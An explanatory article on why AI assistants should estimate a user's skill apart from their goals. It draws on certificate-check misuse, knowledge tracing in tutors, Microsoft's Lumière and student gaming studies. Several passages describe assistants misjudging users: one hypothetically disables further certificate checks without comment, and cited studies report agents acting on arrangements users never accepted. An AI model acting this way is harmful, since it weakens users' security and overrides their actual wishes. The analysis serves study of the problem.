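# Modeling a User's Skill Separately from Their Goals in AI Assistants

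## Why a beginner's mistakes can look like a beginner's wishes

An AI assistant that helps someone with a task needs to estimate what they want and how well they can pursue it. It has to infer both from the same evidence, mostly what the person types and does, so an error in one estimate tends to cause an error in the other. If the assistant overestimates a beginner's knowledge, it will interpret the beginner's mistakes as deliberate choices. Researchers have worked on each problem for decades. Developers of tutoring software use students' answers to estimate what they know, and machine learning researchers who study goal inference use people's choices to estimate what they want.

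Suppose someone is deploying a web application that has to fetch data from another server, and it stops with an error because that server's certificate failed a check. They search for the error message, find a setting that turns off certificate checking, and change it, and the error goes away. They then ask an AI assistant to help with the rest of the deployment.

A certificate is a file that a server presents to prove its identity. In *disabling cert checks* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who wrote the data-transfer tool curl, describes the standard check, in which a program confirms that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the certificate lists the domain the program meant to reach. A program that skips the check can still encrypt its traffic, but an eavesdropper between the two machines could pose as the server and read it. Most failed checks have ordinary causes, such as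 an expired certificate, a wrong clock or a test server that goes by a different name. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), a study of people working in IT, also reports that the cause is often not malicious. So the developer has some reason to treat the error as a nuisance.

The developer may not care about security, or not enough to spend an hour on it when everything else works. But a developer who cares a good deal about security could change the same line of code, with no idea that the setting does anything beyond silencing a message.

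Some developers break certificate checks by mistake, and others do it knowingly. Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, contacted 78 developers of phone apps with broken certificate checks and interviewed the 14 who agreed to talk. Five had turned the check off while working with test servers and forgotten to turn it back on. Three of them saw at once that this was serious. The other two did not, arguing that a network analyser had shown only encrypted data, which was true but irrelevant. Another developer had used a self-signed certificate (one that the server's operator issues without any outside authority) because it was free, and had pasted in code from a forum without knowing the consequences. Some knew the danger but saw no way to avoid it because their customers insisted on self-signed certificates. Only one of the 14 said that insecure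 connections should not be taken too seriously.

That count probably overstates the case for the charitable reading. The 14 interviewees chose to take part, and someone who has just heard from security researchers that their app leaks data has every reason to sound concerned. Three months after the warning, 51 of the 78 had not fixed their apps. Like disabling the check, failing to repair it could reflect either indifference or a lack of skill. Five of the 14 interviewees had not fixed their apps either, and the company behind one banking app needed two attempts even though it had working code.

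Other evidence supports the less charitable reading. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, reports that some developers prioritize functionality over security and let their programs continue after certificate errors. Stenberg still found the habit in February 2025, when he searched GitHub for one way of writing the line that disables curl's certificate check and got about 140,000 matching repositories. A second spelling gave 153,000 more matches. He says some of these uses are legitimate, but on a quick look he found many that were genuine and "mostly sloppy", which could mean either a mistake or a deliberate choice.

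### Skill, goals and values

*Skill* is what a person knows and can do in a domain at a given time. A *goal* is what a person is trying to achieve in the current task. *Values* are what a person cares about across tasks, such as security, honesty or saving time.

The developer in the certificate case almost certainly wants a working deployment. It is less clear whether they value security and whether they have the skill to know what the setting does. Skill is defined for one domain at one time, and both limits matter here. One developer whom Fahl and colleagues interviewed usually built server software for large web services, and had taken the first fix that worked because this was one of the team's first mobile apps. An assistant helping this person with server software would have correctly rated them an expert. And reading one good paragraph about certificates increases a developer's skill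 without changing their values.

*Misattribution* is taking evidence of low skill as evidence of what a person wants, or the reverse. People have the concepts to avoid it, at least when they stop to think. In *Folk Theory of Mind*, Malle (2005) lists five conditions under which people call an action intentional: the agent desired an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to perform the action, had the skill to perform it, and was aware of doing so. (Malle's "skill" is narrower than the one defined above, which also includes some of what he counts as belief.) The developer meets all five conditions for turning off an error message. But a developer who does not understand the setting does not believe the edit will expose users to interception, is not aware of exposing them, and probably does not want to. The same one-line edit can therefore be intentional under one description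 and unintentional under another. Malle also notes that children learn to attribute desires before beliefs, which may be a slight hint as to why "they must not care" comes to mind so easily.

AI companies already ask their models to look past the literal request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, lists several things a model should attend to when given a task, including the person's immediate desires, the final goals behind the request, and "background desiderata", meaning standards the person holds without stating them. For the developer, these might be getting rid of the error, having a working application, and keeping users' passwords safe. The list does not include what the person knows, which determines how much the disabled check reveals about whether the developer cares about password safety.

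### Three ways to get the developer wrong

Suppose the assistant mistakes low skill for indifference and assumes the developer disabled the check because they don't mind the risk. It finishes the deployment without comment, and perhaps disables the check in two other places for consistency. A developer who would happily have fixed the problem ends up with an insecure application, and is unlikely to complain because they don't know about the problem.

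The opposite error is to mistake a deliberate choice for ignorance. A commenter on Stenberg's post had worked on an embedded device that talked to servers on an internal network. The device had no list of trusted authorities and no way to load one, and the servers' certificates were for their public addresses, so the certificate check could not succeed. "We knew it was bad, but it was what the customers needed," the commenter wrote. An assistant that explained interception attacks to this engineer would waste their time, and one that quietly switched the check back on would break the product. The engineer was not indifferent to security, and the team had since added optional support for proper certificates. Someone can value security and still trade it away in a particular case, so a deliberate choice does not show that the person cares little about what they gave up. When a user wants a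 bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, Askell and colleagues advise the model to voice its concerns and then try to do it the user's way.

A subtler misattribution is to take a lack of skill as evidence of a wish to learn. The developer may care about security, not understand certificates, and want only for someone to make the connection safe so that they can get on with the rest. Askell and colleagues make roughly this point when they say that a person who asks for code might not want to learn how to write it, unless they have expressed a desire to improve. OpenAI's counterpart document, the *Model Spec* (2025), likewise says that a bare request for code leaves open whether the person wants an explanation or just something that runs.

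The app developers' behavior partly supports this. Ten of the 14 accepted the researchers' help, and seven of those used the researchers' code to adopt a stricter check than the default. But Fahl and colleagues concluded that educating developers would not solve the problem, because most of them mainly want an app that works and do not put network security first. They proposed having the phone's operating system do the checking instead, which would protect users without requiring developers to write the checking code or learn anything about certificates.

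How much this matters depends on the assistant's task. For a single reply, the assistant may hardly need to know whether the developer chose the setting deliberately or by mistake. It can say in one sentence that the setting lets someone impersonate the server, and offer to trust the test server's certificate instead. That helps a developer who did not know about the risk and barely slows down one who did. OpenAI asks its models to identify which of their actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and to check with the user when that seems warranted. This is harder when an assistant works alone across hundreds of files and cannot stop at each one.

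### What the assistant writes down

Mistaking a lack of skill for a preference also matters more when the assistant keeps notes about its users and loads them into later conversations. It could describe the same afternoon's work as "prefers to skip certificate checks" or as "did not know in March what the setting does." The first note would give the assistant a reason to skip the check in later projects, while the second would be out of date as soon as the user learned what the setting does.

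Some designs list a user's skills and preferences together. *MAPLE* (2026), a proposed memory architecture for AI agents, includes an example in which the system passes the model a line headed "User preferences" that contains the entry "has PyTorch expertise" (PyTorch is a programming library for machine learning). Others treat habits as preferences. One baseline prompt in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) tells the model to assume that a user prefers the value they have often chosen. Under that rule, the model would assume that a developer who disabled the check in three projects because they knew no other fix prefers to disable it. By contrast, *HabitusMem* (2026) stores each claim about the user with the observations behind it, so that an agent can distinguish something the user has said repeatedly from something inferred from a single choice.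 This would at least help keep the agent from treating the developer's one edit as a settled view.

AI assistants can record a passing remark about skill as a lasting fact about the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), simulated users mentioned during an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Three of the five models tested recorded this in their notes every time, and the other two did so in 99% and 78% of cases. One model's note also included an instruction to avoid making tasks feel overwhelming, which turns a statement about ability into a policy on how to treat the person. The evidence that such notes do damage is weaker. Four of the five models left out critical information more often in later answers on other subjects, but the increase was clear for only one when Cahyono compared these answers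 with those given after the same chat without the remark. A stored preference had a larger effect, as the share of one model's answers that missed something critical rose from 16% to 64% with the line "prefers short, simple answers" in memory.

The note may not even reflect anything the person did. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that propose a standing arrangement which the user ignores. One agent later carried out such proposals in 26% of cases, and in 53% once the researchers showed it the text of the proposals. If the assistant had suggested disabling the check and the developer had ignored the suggestion, a later session might treat it as the developer's own rule.

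### Hidden states and Bayes' rule

Statistics offers a standard way to reason about causes that nobody can see. A *hidden state* is a fact about a person that others cannot observe directly but that affects what the person does, such as whether the developer knows what the setting does. A *prior* is how probable each possible hidden state is before the new evidence comes in. A *likelihood* is how probable the observed behaviour would be if a particular hidden state were the true one. *Bayes' rule* says that the probability of a hidden state, given the behaviour, is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood:

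$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{state}) \times P(\text{state})$$

The rule shows why the disabled check is such poor evidence. A developer who does not care would quite likely turn it off, and so would one who does not know what it does. Because the two likelihoods are close, the assistant should keep roughly the belief it started with. That belief might lean towards ignorance for a first-time deployer, but should not for a security engineer. To learn more, the assistant needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as a comment beside the line saying "test server only". The developer's reaction to a plain explanation of the risk is probably better evidence, because the explanation removes the gap in knowledge, so what they do next depends more on what they care about. Putting numbers on these judgments makes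 the comparison a short calculation.

Research on tutoring and research on goal inference both use this kind of reasoning, and each simplifies it by holding either skill or goals fixed. A tutoring program sets the exercise and assumes that the student is trying to solve it, so a wrong answer counts as evidence about skill. Knowledge tracing, which estimates what a learner knows over time from their record of answers, relies on this assumption. Goal inference usually holds skill fixed instead. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes the usual approach, which assumes that people choose the best action for their purposes, apart from some random noise, so that their choices reveal what they want.

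Applied to the developer, each assumption produces one of the errors described above. A program that assumes it knows the goal would mistake the embedded-device engineer's decision for a gap in knowledge, while one that assumes the user is skilled would conclude that the confused developer does not care about security. More data would not correct this second error. Random noise can account for an occasional slip, but someone who misunderstands a setting gets it wrong the same way on every project, so each repetition looks like further evidence of indifference. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value. Evans and colleagues instead inferred beliefs and preferences together from the same actions, and found that a handful of actions often fits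 several quite different combinations of the two.

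## The 1990s: tutors that estimate knowledge and office software that infers goals

In the early 1990s, two research groups built software that followed people's work step by step and kept revising its estimates about them. At Carnegie Mellon University, Albert Corbett and John Anderson used a programming tutor to estimate what each student knew. At Microsoft, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues tried to infer Excel users' goals. Both groups treated the user's knowledge or goals as a hidden state to be inferred from behaviour. Corbett and Anderson had the easier problem because their software chose each student's task.

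### A tutor that sets the goal

The tutor in Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (1992) taught people to write short programs in Lisp, Pascal or Prolog. In one early Lisp exercise, students had to write a function call that returns c from the list (c d e). The tutor contained several hundred rules for writing programs and could use them to solve each exercise alongside the student. It compared each step the student entered with the steps its rules would produce at that point. It accepted a match and flagged anything else as an error.

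Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, give an example of one of these small rules from algebra: when the goal is to find X in an equation of the form aX = b, divide both sides by a. The tutor could identify the student's goal from the box they clicked on, because the designers had tied each box in the interface to one step of the solution. The algebra tutor sometimes had to make a very modest guess about the goal, because students could fill in its worksheet in almost any order. If a student asked for help without selecting a cell, the tutor offered help with the question they had last worked on.

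The remaining question was which rules the student knew. The tutor was already generally effective, but some students struggled. An estimate of their knowledge would let the software give them more practice on the rules they had not learned.

### Four numbers for each skill

Corbett and Anderson treated each rule as a separate skill that a student either has or has not learned. The tutor cannot observe this directly, so it stores the probability that the student has learned the skill. Researchers now call the method *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, or BKT. According to *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021), the name came later because the original work did not present the method in any particular statistical framework, although its formulas agree with Bayes' rule.

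BKT needs four numbers for each skill:

- The *prior*, $L_0$, is the probability that the student already knows the skill before first using it in the tutor, for instance from reading the textbook.
- The *learning rate*, $T$, is the probability that a student who does not know the skill learns it from one attempt.
- The *guess* rate, $G$, is the probability of a right answer from a student who does not know the skill.
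- The *slip* rate, $S$, is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does know it.

Let $L$ be the tutor's estimate, just before an answer, that the student knows the skill. A right answer can come from a student who knows the skill and does not slip, or from one who does not know it and guesses well. Bayes' rule gives the share of the total that belongs to the first case:

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}$$

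A wrong answer comes either from a slip or from a student who does not know the skill and fails to guess:

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{LS}{LS + (1-L)(1-G)}$$

The student may also have learned something from the attempt, including from the tutor's feedback. If $P$ is the result of whichever formula applied, the new estimate is

$$L_{\text{new}} = P + (1-P)T$$

The learning rate is the same after a right and a wrong answer. Finally, the tutor can predict the next answer by adding up the two ways of getting it right:

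$$P(\text{next answer right}) = L_{\text{new}}(1-S) + (1-L_{\text{new}})G$$

### A worked example

Suppose a student is practising the algebra rule above. The prior is 0.40, the guess rate 0.20, the slip rate 0.10 and the learning rate 0.15. These values are invented, but they are not unusual. When Badrinath and colleagues fitted BKT to classroom data on factoring polynomials, they got a prior of 0.17, a learning rate of 0.13 and a guess rate of 0.26.

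The student gets the first problem wrong. A student who knows the rule and slips accounts for 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 of the probability, and one who does not know it and fails to guess accounts for 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. The chance that this student knew the rule is therefore 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08. The learning step then adds 0.92 × 0.15, which brings the estimate to about 0.22. The next three answers are right:

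| Answer | Estimate before | After Bayes' rule | After the learning step | Predicted chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Right | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Right | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

The prediction never rises above 0.90, no matter how many answers the student gets right, because even a student who knows the rule slips one time in ten.

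In the first row, nearly two-thirds of the new estimate of 0.22 comes from the learning step, which does not depend on anything the student did. This is reasonable if the student read the feedback and thought about the mistake, but if the student was not paying attention, the estimate includes learning that probably did not happen.

### What the tutor did with the estimate

Corbett and Anderson used the estimate for *mastery learning*, in which a student keeps practising a topic until they know it. Each section of the course introduced a few rules and began with a fixed set of exercises. The tutor then chose further exercises until its estimate for every rule in the section was at least 0.95. In the example, the student would pass after the third right answer. Students could see their progress on a "skill meter", which had a shaded bar for each rule and a tick beside each rule they had mastered.

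Corbett and colleagues report a test of this scheme with 25 students, who worked through five sections of the Lisp course. They did 38 required exercises and an average of 29 more that the tutor chose. On the tests, 56% of them reached 90% correct, compared with 24% of 21 students who did only the required exercises. Because the first group also practiced much more, the comparison cannot separate the effect of choosing the right exercises from the effect of doing more of them.

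The model's predictions were decent on average but consistently too high. It predicted scores of 94%, 89% and 86% on the three tests, and the students got 88%, 81% and 81%. For individual students, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was weak on the first test (0.24, not statistically significant) and fairly strong on the third (0.66).

In their 1992 study, Corbett and Anderson had also found that students who needed more exercises to reach mastery scored lower on a later quiz (a correlation of −0.44), even though the tutor had rated them all as masters. If mastery meant the same thing for everyone, the number of exercises should not have predicted the score. One possible reason was that the tutor used the same four numbers for every student. When the researchers split the class by quiz score and fitted each half separately, the higher-scoring half had a higher average prior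 (0.63 against 0.49) and a slightly higher learning rate. Later versions adjusted all four numbers for each student according to their errors so far. The adjustment multiplied the odds by a weight, so a weight of 2 would raise a learning rate of 0.15 to 0.26.

Predictions stayed too high even with these adjustments, and two follow-up studies looked for the cause. Corbett and colleagues considered whether students tried less hard on the test than in the tutor, forgot material in between, or could not apply what they had learned to the test. They argued against a loss of motivation because the students who fell short of their predicted scores spent longer on the test than the others. They rejected forgetting because the size of the error was unrelated to how long before the test students had covered the material. They proposed that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the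 tutor, such as choosing whichever operation the skill meter had not yet ticked off. Consistent with this, the error was largest for students who knew the fewest facts about the subject (a correlation of −0.63).

The argument against motivation as an explanation is the weakest part of this analysis, because time is a rough measure of effort, since a student who is lost also takes longer. But motivation was the right thing to ask about, because the model could not represent a student who had stopped trying.

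### What the model takes for granted

Like tutoring software in general, BKT assumes that the exercise sets the goal and that the student is trying to reach it. The original version also assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned, although later versions add a chance of forgetting.

If the student whose estimate stands at 0.98 gets bored and types nonsense for the next three problems, the estimate falls to 0.88, then 0.55, then 0.26. The model assumes that students neither forget nor get bored, so it allows only two explanations for the errors. Either the student knows the rule and slipped three times, or they never knew it and their earlier right answers were lucky guesses. With these parameters, three slips have a probability of one in a thousand and three lucky guesses eight in a thousand, so the estimate shifts toward the second explanation. The tutor ends up with a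 low estimate of the student's past and present knowledge, although only their interest changed.

The estimate can also be too high. In the example, it cannot fall below about 0.17 however many wrong answers the student gives, because the learning step keeps adding to it. From that floor, three right answers in a row raise it above 0.95. The estimate depends on the right answers being the student's own work, and Corbett and colleagues note that high school students in a computer room help each other, which can be good for learning but makes the estimates less valid.

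High school classes also had fixed hours, so the mathematics tutors capped the number of problems in each section and moved students on when they reached the cap. In one Pittsburgh school, on average, only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section before moving on. Students seem to have been engaged in these classes, at least while an observer was present. Corbett and colleagues cite a field study in which Janet Schofield saw students arrive early, work past the bell and compete to fill their skill meters first. Such competition could make students try harder, but it also gives them a reason to care about the meter itself.

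### One learning curve, several explanations

Even if every student is trying, someone still has to choose the four numbers, usually by fitting them to the records of earlier students. Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that these records can't determine which numbers are right. They gave three sets of parameters that predict the same curve of improving performance but give completely different estimates of how many students know the skill. The last two columns below follow from their numbers.

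| Parameter set | Prior | Guess | Slip | Learning rate | First answer right | Second answer right, if the first was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% | 95% |
| Some guessing | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% | 74% |
| Frequent guessing | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 53% | 58% |

All three sets imply that 53% of students will get the first question right. Under the first set, more than half of students know the skill at the outset, while under the third almost nobody does. The third set's high guess rate is plausible because it resembles the values for a reading tutor that listened to children read aloud and often scored misread words as correct. Beck and Chang calculated that students would need 24 practice opportunities to reach mastery under the first set and 32 under the third.

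Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if the data can in principle single out one set of parameter values. Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, showed where the ambiguity comes from. Averaged over many students, the chance of a right answer after $j$ earlier opportunities is

$$P(C_j) = 1 - S - (1-S-G)(1-L_0)(1-T)^j$$

The guess rate and the prior appear only in the product $(1-S-G)(1-L_0)$. Raising one and lowering the other by the right amount leaves the product unchanged, so the whole curve stays the same. The product is about 0.42 for all three of Beck and Chang's parameter sets.

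But a tutor has each student's sequence of answers as well as the class average, and those sequences differ under the three sets of parameters. If nobody guesses correctly, a right first answer shows that the student knows the skill, so the second will be right 95% of the time. If nearly all right answers are guesses, a right first answer is little help in predicting the second. Van de Sande concluded that the ambiguity disappears once the model uses individual sequences that contain both right and wrong answers. In *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) used a general result about models with hidden states to reach the same conclusion, that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions.

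So Beck and Chang's claim was too strong as a statement about BKT, but their experiment still shows that fitting can go badly wrong in practice. They used records from 360 children, mostly aged six to eight, who had read about 1.95 million words to the reading tutor, and they treated each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. An ordinary fit implied that an average child would need 5,306 encounters with "Rome" to master it, and 22,313 with "twist". When Beck and Chang specified in advance which parameter values were plausible, for example that the prior was probably near 0.6, the figures fell to 16 and 15.

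Predictions of the children's actual reading barely improved, going from 0.614 to 0.620 on a standard accuracy measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictive accuracy alone would have given a developer almost no reason to prefer the sensible model over the absurd one. But there was some outside evidence for the sensible model. Children should already know common words better than rare ones, and word frequency explained 16% of the variation in the new priors, compared with 1% in the old ones.

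The ambiguity in the average curve probably does not explain the absurd figures, since the ordinary fit also used individual sequences. Part of the reason may be that there was little data for some words, or that children do not learn the way the model describes. Doroudi and Brunskill generated artificial data from other models of learning, fitted BKT to it, and found that the best-fitting parameters could contradict their intended meaning. They call this *semantic model degeneracy*. In a degenerate model, for instance, students who do not know a skill may be more likely to answer correctly than students who do, so a right answer lowers the estimate of their knowledge.

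Researchers have proposed several limits on the parameters to prevent this. The fitting code for the Carnegie Mellon tutors capped the guess rate at 0.30. Others required both the guess and the slip rate to be below one half, on the grounds that higher values make no sense. Van de Sande derived the weaker condition that the two must add up to less than 1, which is exactly what it takes for a right answer to count in the student's favour, and a ceiling on the learning rate:

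$$T < 1 - \frac{S}{1-G}$$

In the worked example the ceiling is 0.875, far above the actual value of 0.15. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*, add a lower limit on the prior. It has to exceed the floor that repeated wrong answers lead to, which is

$$\frac{(1-G)T}{1-S-G}$$

or 0.17 in the example. Below this value a wrong answer raises the estimate. A student who started at 0.10 and got the first problem wrong would end up at 0.16. Shchepakin and colleagues rule such cases out because a wrong answer should count against mastery. This is a choice about what the estimate ought to do, and one could defend the rise, since a complete beginner may well learn something from a corrected mistake.

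Later researchers also estimated slip and guess from the context of each answer. All of these limits keep the skill estimate consistent with what the parameters mean, but they don't help if the student has stopped trying to solve the exercise.

### Lumière and the spreadsheet user's goal

People using a spreadsheet set their own tasks. Someone who opens and closes three menus may be looking for a way to draw a chart or print on one page, or may just be exploring. Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, tried to infer which of these goals the user had. In *The Lumiere Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe the Excel prototype they first showed to the company's Office division in January 1994.

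They first tested how well people could do the job. They gave spreadsheet tasks to volunteers with varying Excel experience and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but did not know the tasks. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person plays the part of the machine.

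The experts could identify goals from the screen alone, but with difficulty. They were usually unsure what the person was trying to do and whether help would be worth offering, and sometimes they recognized the goal suddenly after a period of confusion. Bad advice was harmful because volunteers read it carefully, even though they knew the system was experimental, and often tried the features it mentioned. The expert then took this as confirmation of the guess and gave more advice based on it.

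This is a serious problem for any assistant that infers goals while giving advice. Once it makes a suggestion, the user's next action is partly a result of that suggestion, so that action is no longer independent evidence of what they wanted. Over time, the experts became more cautious, breaking their advice into small steps and making it conditional with phrases like "if you are trying to do x, then...". Horvitz and colleagues describe these studies only qualitatively and don't report how often the experts guessed right.

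### How Lumière represented goals and skill

The prototype used a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables affect the probabilities of others. Horvitz and colleagues distinguish a user's goals from their *needs*, the information or automated actions that would save them time or effort in reaching those goals. Needs depend on goals and on the user's competence with the software. Competence depends on the user's background and any help they have already had.

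Two people with the same goal can therefore have different needs. Someone who has never made a chart in Excel may need instructions, while an experienced user may need no help.

The hidden variables affect things the software can observe. Needs affect what users do with the mouse and keyboard and which words they type when they ask for help. Goals also affect the user's documents, such as whether a spreadsheet contains a chart and whether that chart is on the screen. The state of a document is useful evidence because it depends less on skill. For example, a half-finished chart suggests that the user wants a chart, even if they are struggling to make it.

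In the Wizard of Oz studies, the team identified behaviour that seemed to show a user needed help, including searching through several menus, pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing an action, and doing something the long way when a shortcut existed. Most of these signs can also occur when a user doesn't need help, and the network accounted for some of the other explanations. For example, a pause might mean that the user needed help or that something unrelated to the task had distracted them. Doing something the long way is harder to interpret, because the user may not know the shortcut, or may know it and prefer their usual method.

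Excel did not normally report such behaviour, so the developers made a special version that reported menu visits, dialog boxes and selections. They also wrote a small language for combining these into larger events, such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The finished prototype covered roughly 40 problems and recognized about 600 terms in typed questions. The developers set the network's probabilities with experts' help, whereas the tutors' parameters came from fitting the model to student records.

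Goals change from minute to minute, so older actions have to count for less. For some kinds of evidence, the experts specified a half-life, measured in actions since the event. Skill changes much more slowly, so Lumière's variable for the user's expertise could carry over from one period to the next while the goals changed.

The prototype kept that information in a profile stored on the computer between sessions. In the simplest version, users told the program how experienced they were, and it used probabilities that experts had supplied for people at that level. A more elaborate version updated the profile when someone completed telltale tasks or spent time reading a help topic. The program also counted the problems a user seemed to run into during a session and, at the end, recommended topics to read later.

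Some invented numbers show how the profile would matter. Suppose half of beginners would welcome help at a given moment but only one in ten experts would, and that searching through menus and then pausing is four times as likely for users who would welcome help as for those who would not. By Bayes' rule, a beginner who does this has an 80% chance of wanting help, and an expert has a 31% chance. The program draws different conclusions from the same behaviour because it estimates skill separately.

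### Deciding when to interrupt

Knowing that someone probably needs help does not settle whether to offer it. Horvitz and colleagues' answer was to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Take the simplest case, in which a welcome suggestion brings a benefit $b$ and an unwelcome one has a cost $c$. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants help, offering it is worthwhile when $pb$ exceeds $(1-p)c$, or

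$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If an unwelcome suggestion bothers the user as much as a welcome one helps, the threshold is 50%, so the beginner above should get the suggestion and the expert should not. If the user minds interruptions nine times as much as they value the help, the threshold rises to 90%, and even the beginner should not get the suggestion.

The prototype mostly used a simpler rule, offering help when the probability passed a threshold that users could set with a "volume control" in the help window. The team also experimented with calculating the threshold from the benefits and drawbacks of offering help, based on how users felt about being alerted. If nobody responded to an offer, the window displayed a brief apology for the distraction and disappeared, and the program did not repeat the offer until its estimate of what the user most likely needed had changed.

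Setting the threshold by hand makes sense because how much someone minds being interrupted is a personal preference. Stating it with a slider is more reliable than having the program infer it from pauses and mouse movements. Horvitz and colleagues also noted that the program could ask people about their goals, although most of their work on the Excel prototype concentrated on watching users and waiting for their questions.

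### What reached Office 97

In January 1997 Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that offered help in Office 97 programs and whose best-known form was a paper clip. Microsoft based parts of it on the Lumière prototype. It covered far more possible goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but its reasoning was shallower. It considered only a few simple, recent actions, and when a user typed a question, it analysed the words without considering what the user had just been doing.

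According to Horvitz and colleagues, the released Office Assistant also kept no lasting profile of users and did not reason about their competence. It did not use the probability that someone needed help, or the expected utility of helping, to decide when to interrupt. Its inferences were available only when a user asked for assistance. On this account, Lumière's probability estimates were not the reason the paper clip became known for interrupting people.

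Horvitz and colleagues published no measurements of how often the Excel prototype identified the right goal, or of whether its help saved anyone time. It is therefore possible, but not established, that users would have liked the product better if Microsoft had kept the missing parts. The prototype's design shows that a program can represent goals and skill separately, but not how accurate either estimate would have been.

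### People who want help in different ways

A user who closes every suggestion without reading it may already know what it says, may be doing something else, or may dislike being helped by software. Lumière had variables for the first two explanations. It largely left the third to a "volume control" that let users adjust how readily it offered help.

Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, also tried to infer this third factor. They combined a person's personality and current mood into a "user's type", which they estimated in real time with a Bayesian network that tracks changes from one moment to the next. Their program for helping users edit text predicted how the user, in their current state, would react to each action it could take. It followed a *myopic* policy, choosing the action that looked best for the next step without planning further ahead.

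In simulations, the program identified a user's type quickly and benefited from adapting to it, even when the user's attitudes changed. The simulated users followed the program's own model of user behaviour, so this was an easy test. Hui and Boutilier then built a more realistic model from behavioural data on 45 people and tried four policies with four people. They called the adaptive policy's results encouraging and the experiments preliminary, which seems right given how few people took part.

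In a follow-up on the burden of unwanted help, *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces*, Hui, Gustafson and colleagues (2008) divided the effects of an interface's actions into four factors: the effort of processing the information, the effort saved, the part of the screen that a suggestion covers, and the clutter of extra features. They measured the last two in two experiments with users. They again used a simulation to test whether the resulting assistant could adapt to people with different preferences.

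### A known goal and an unknown one

Much of the difference in design between the tutors and Lumière comes from their different purposes. Corbett and colleagues write that they aimed more to change what students know than to accommodate students' preferences. Fixing the goal suits that aim, and it also made the skill estimates easy to check. The researchers tested students on the same material, compared the scores with the predictions, and found that the predictions were too high.

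Lumière represented both the user's goal and their skill, which made it much harder to check. No test can show what someone was trying to do in a spreadsheet at a given moment, and their reaction to a suggestion is poor evidence of it, as the hidden experts had found. The developers also had to specify how goals, skill and behaviour were related for each problem the program covered, while BKT needs only four numbers for each skill and a record of right and wrong answers.

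By the 1999–2000 school year, about 150 American schools were using the Carnegie Mellon mathematics tutors, which estimated students' skill at tasks the software had set. The Office Assistant ranked its users' possible goals but did not estimate their skill.

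## 2004 to 2015: when a student who stops trying looks like one who has forgotten

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) confuses skill with intent when a student stops trying, because it treats a bored student's careless answers as evidence that they know less. How much this matters depends on how often students stop trying and whether the tutor's records contain other signs of it. Between 2004 and 2015, researchers studied both questions, mostly in school mathematics classes.

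### Gaming the system

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 who spent two class periods learning to draw scatterplots with tutoring software from Carnegie Mellon. Two observers watched each student for 20 seconds at a time, in a fixed order, while appearing to look at someone else. They made 563 observations, about eight per student, and sorted them into six categories, including working, chatting about something else and staring into space.

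One category was *gaming the system*, which means getting through a tutor's exercises by exploiting its hints and feedback instead of solving them. A student might type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the tutor accepted a number, or ask for hints as fast as possible until the last one gave the answer. Baker later wrote in *Gaming the System* that the team had set out to study off-task behaviour in general rather than gaming, and that a study designed to test a single hypothesis would have left gaming out.

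Students spent only 3% of their time gaming and 11% in off-topic conversation. But gaming was the only off-task behaviour with a statistically significant correlation with post-test scores (−0.38). Pre-test scores predicted post-test scores about equally well (0.32). The correlation was −0.19 for off-topic conversation and −0.08 for inactivity.

Eight students gamed in more than 10% of their observations. They did badly on the final test, but they had also started out knowing very little, so Baker and colleagues compared them with students who had started equally low and never gamed:

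| Group | Students | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, low score before | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

With only eight students in the first group, the gap between 44% and 68% could be chance (p = 0.10). The study was also observational, so it cannot show that gaming caused the lower scores. The more useful result here may be that gaming is evidence about both skill and effort. None of the eight had scored above 17% beforehand, so a student who games often is probably a beginner, though most beginners did not game.

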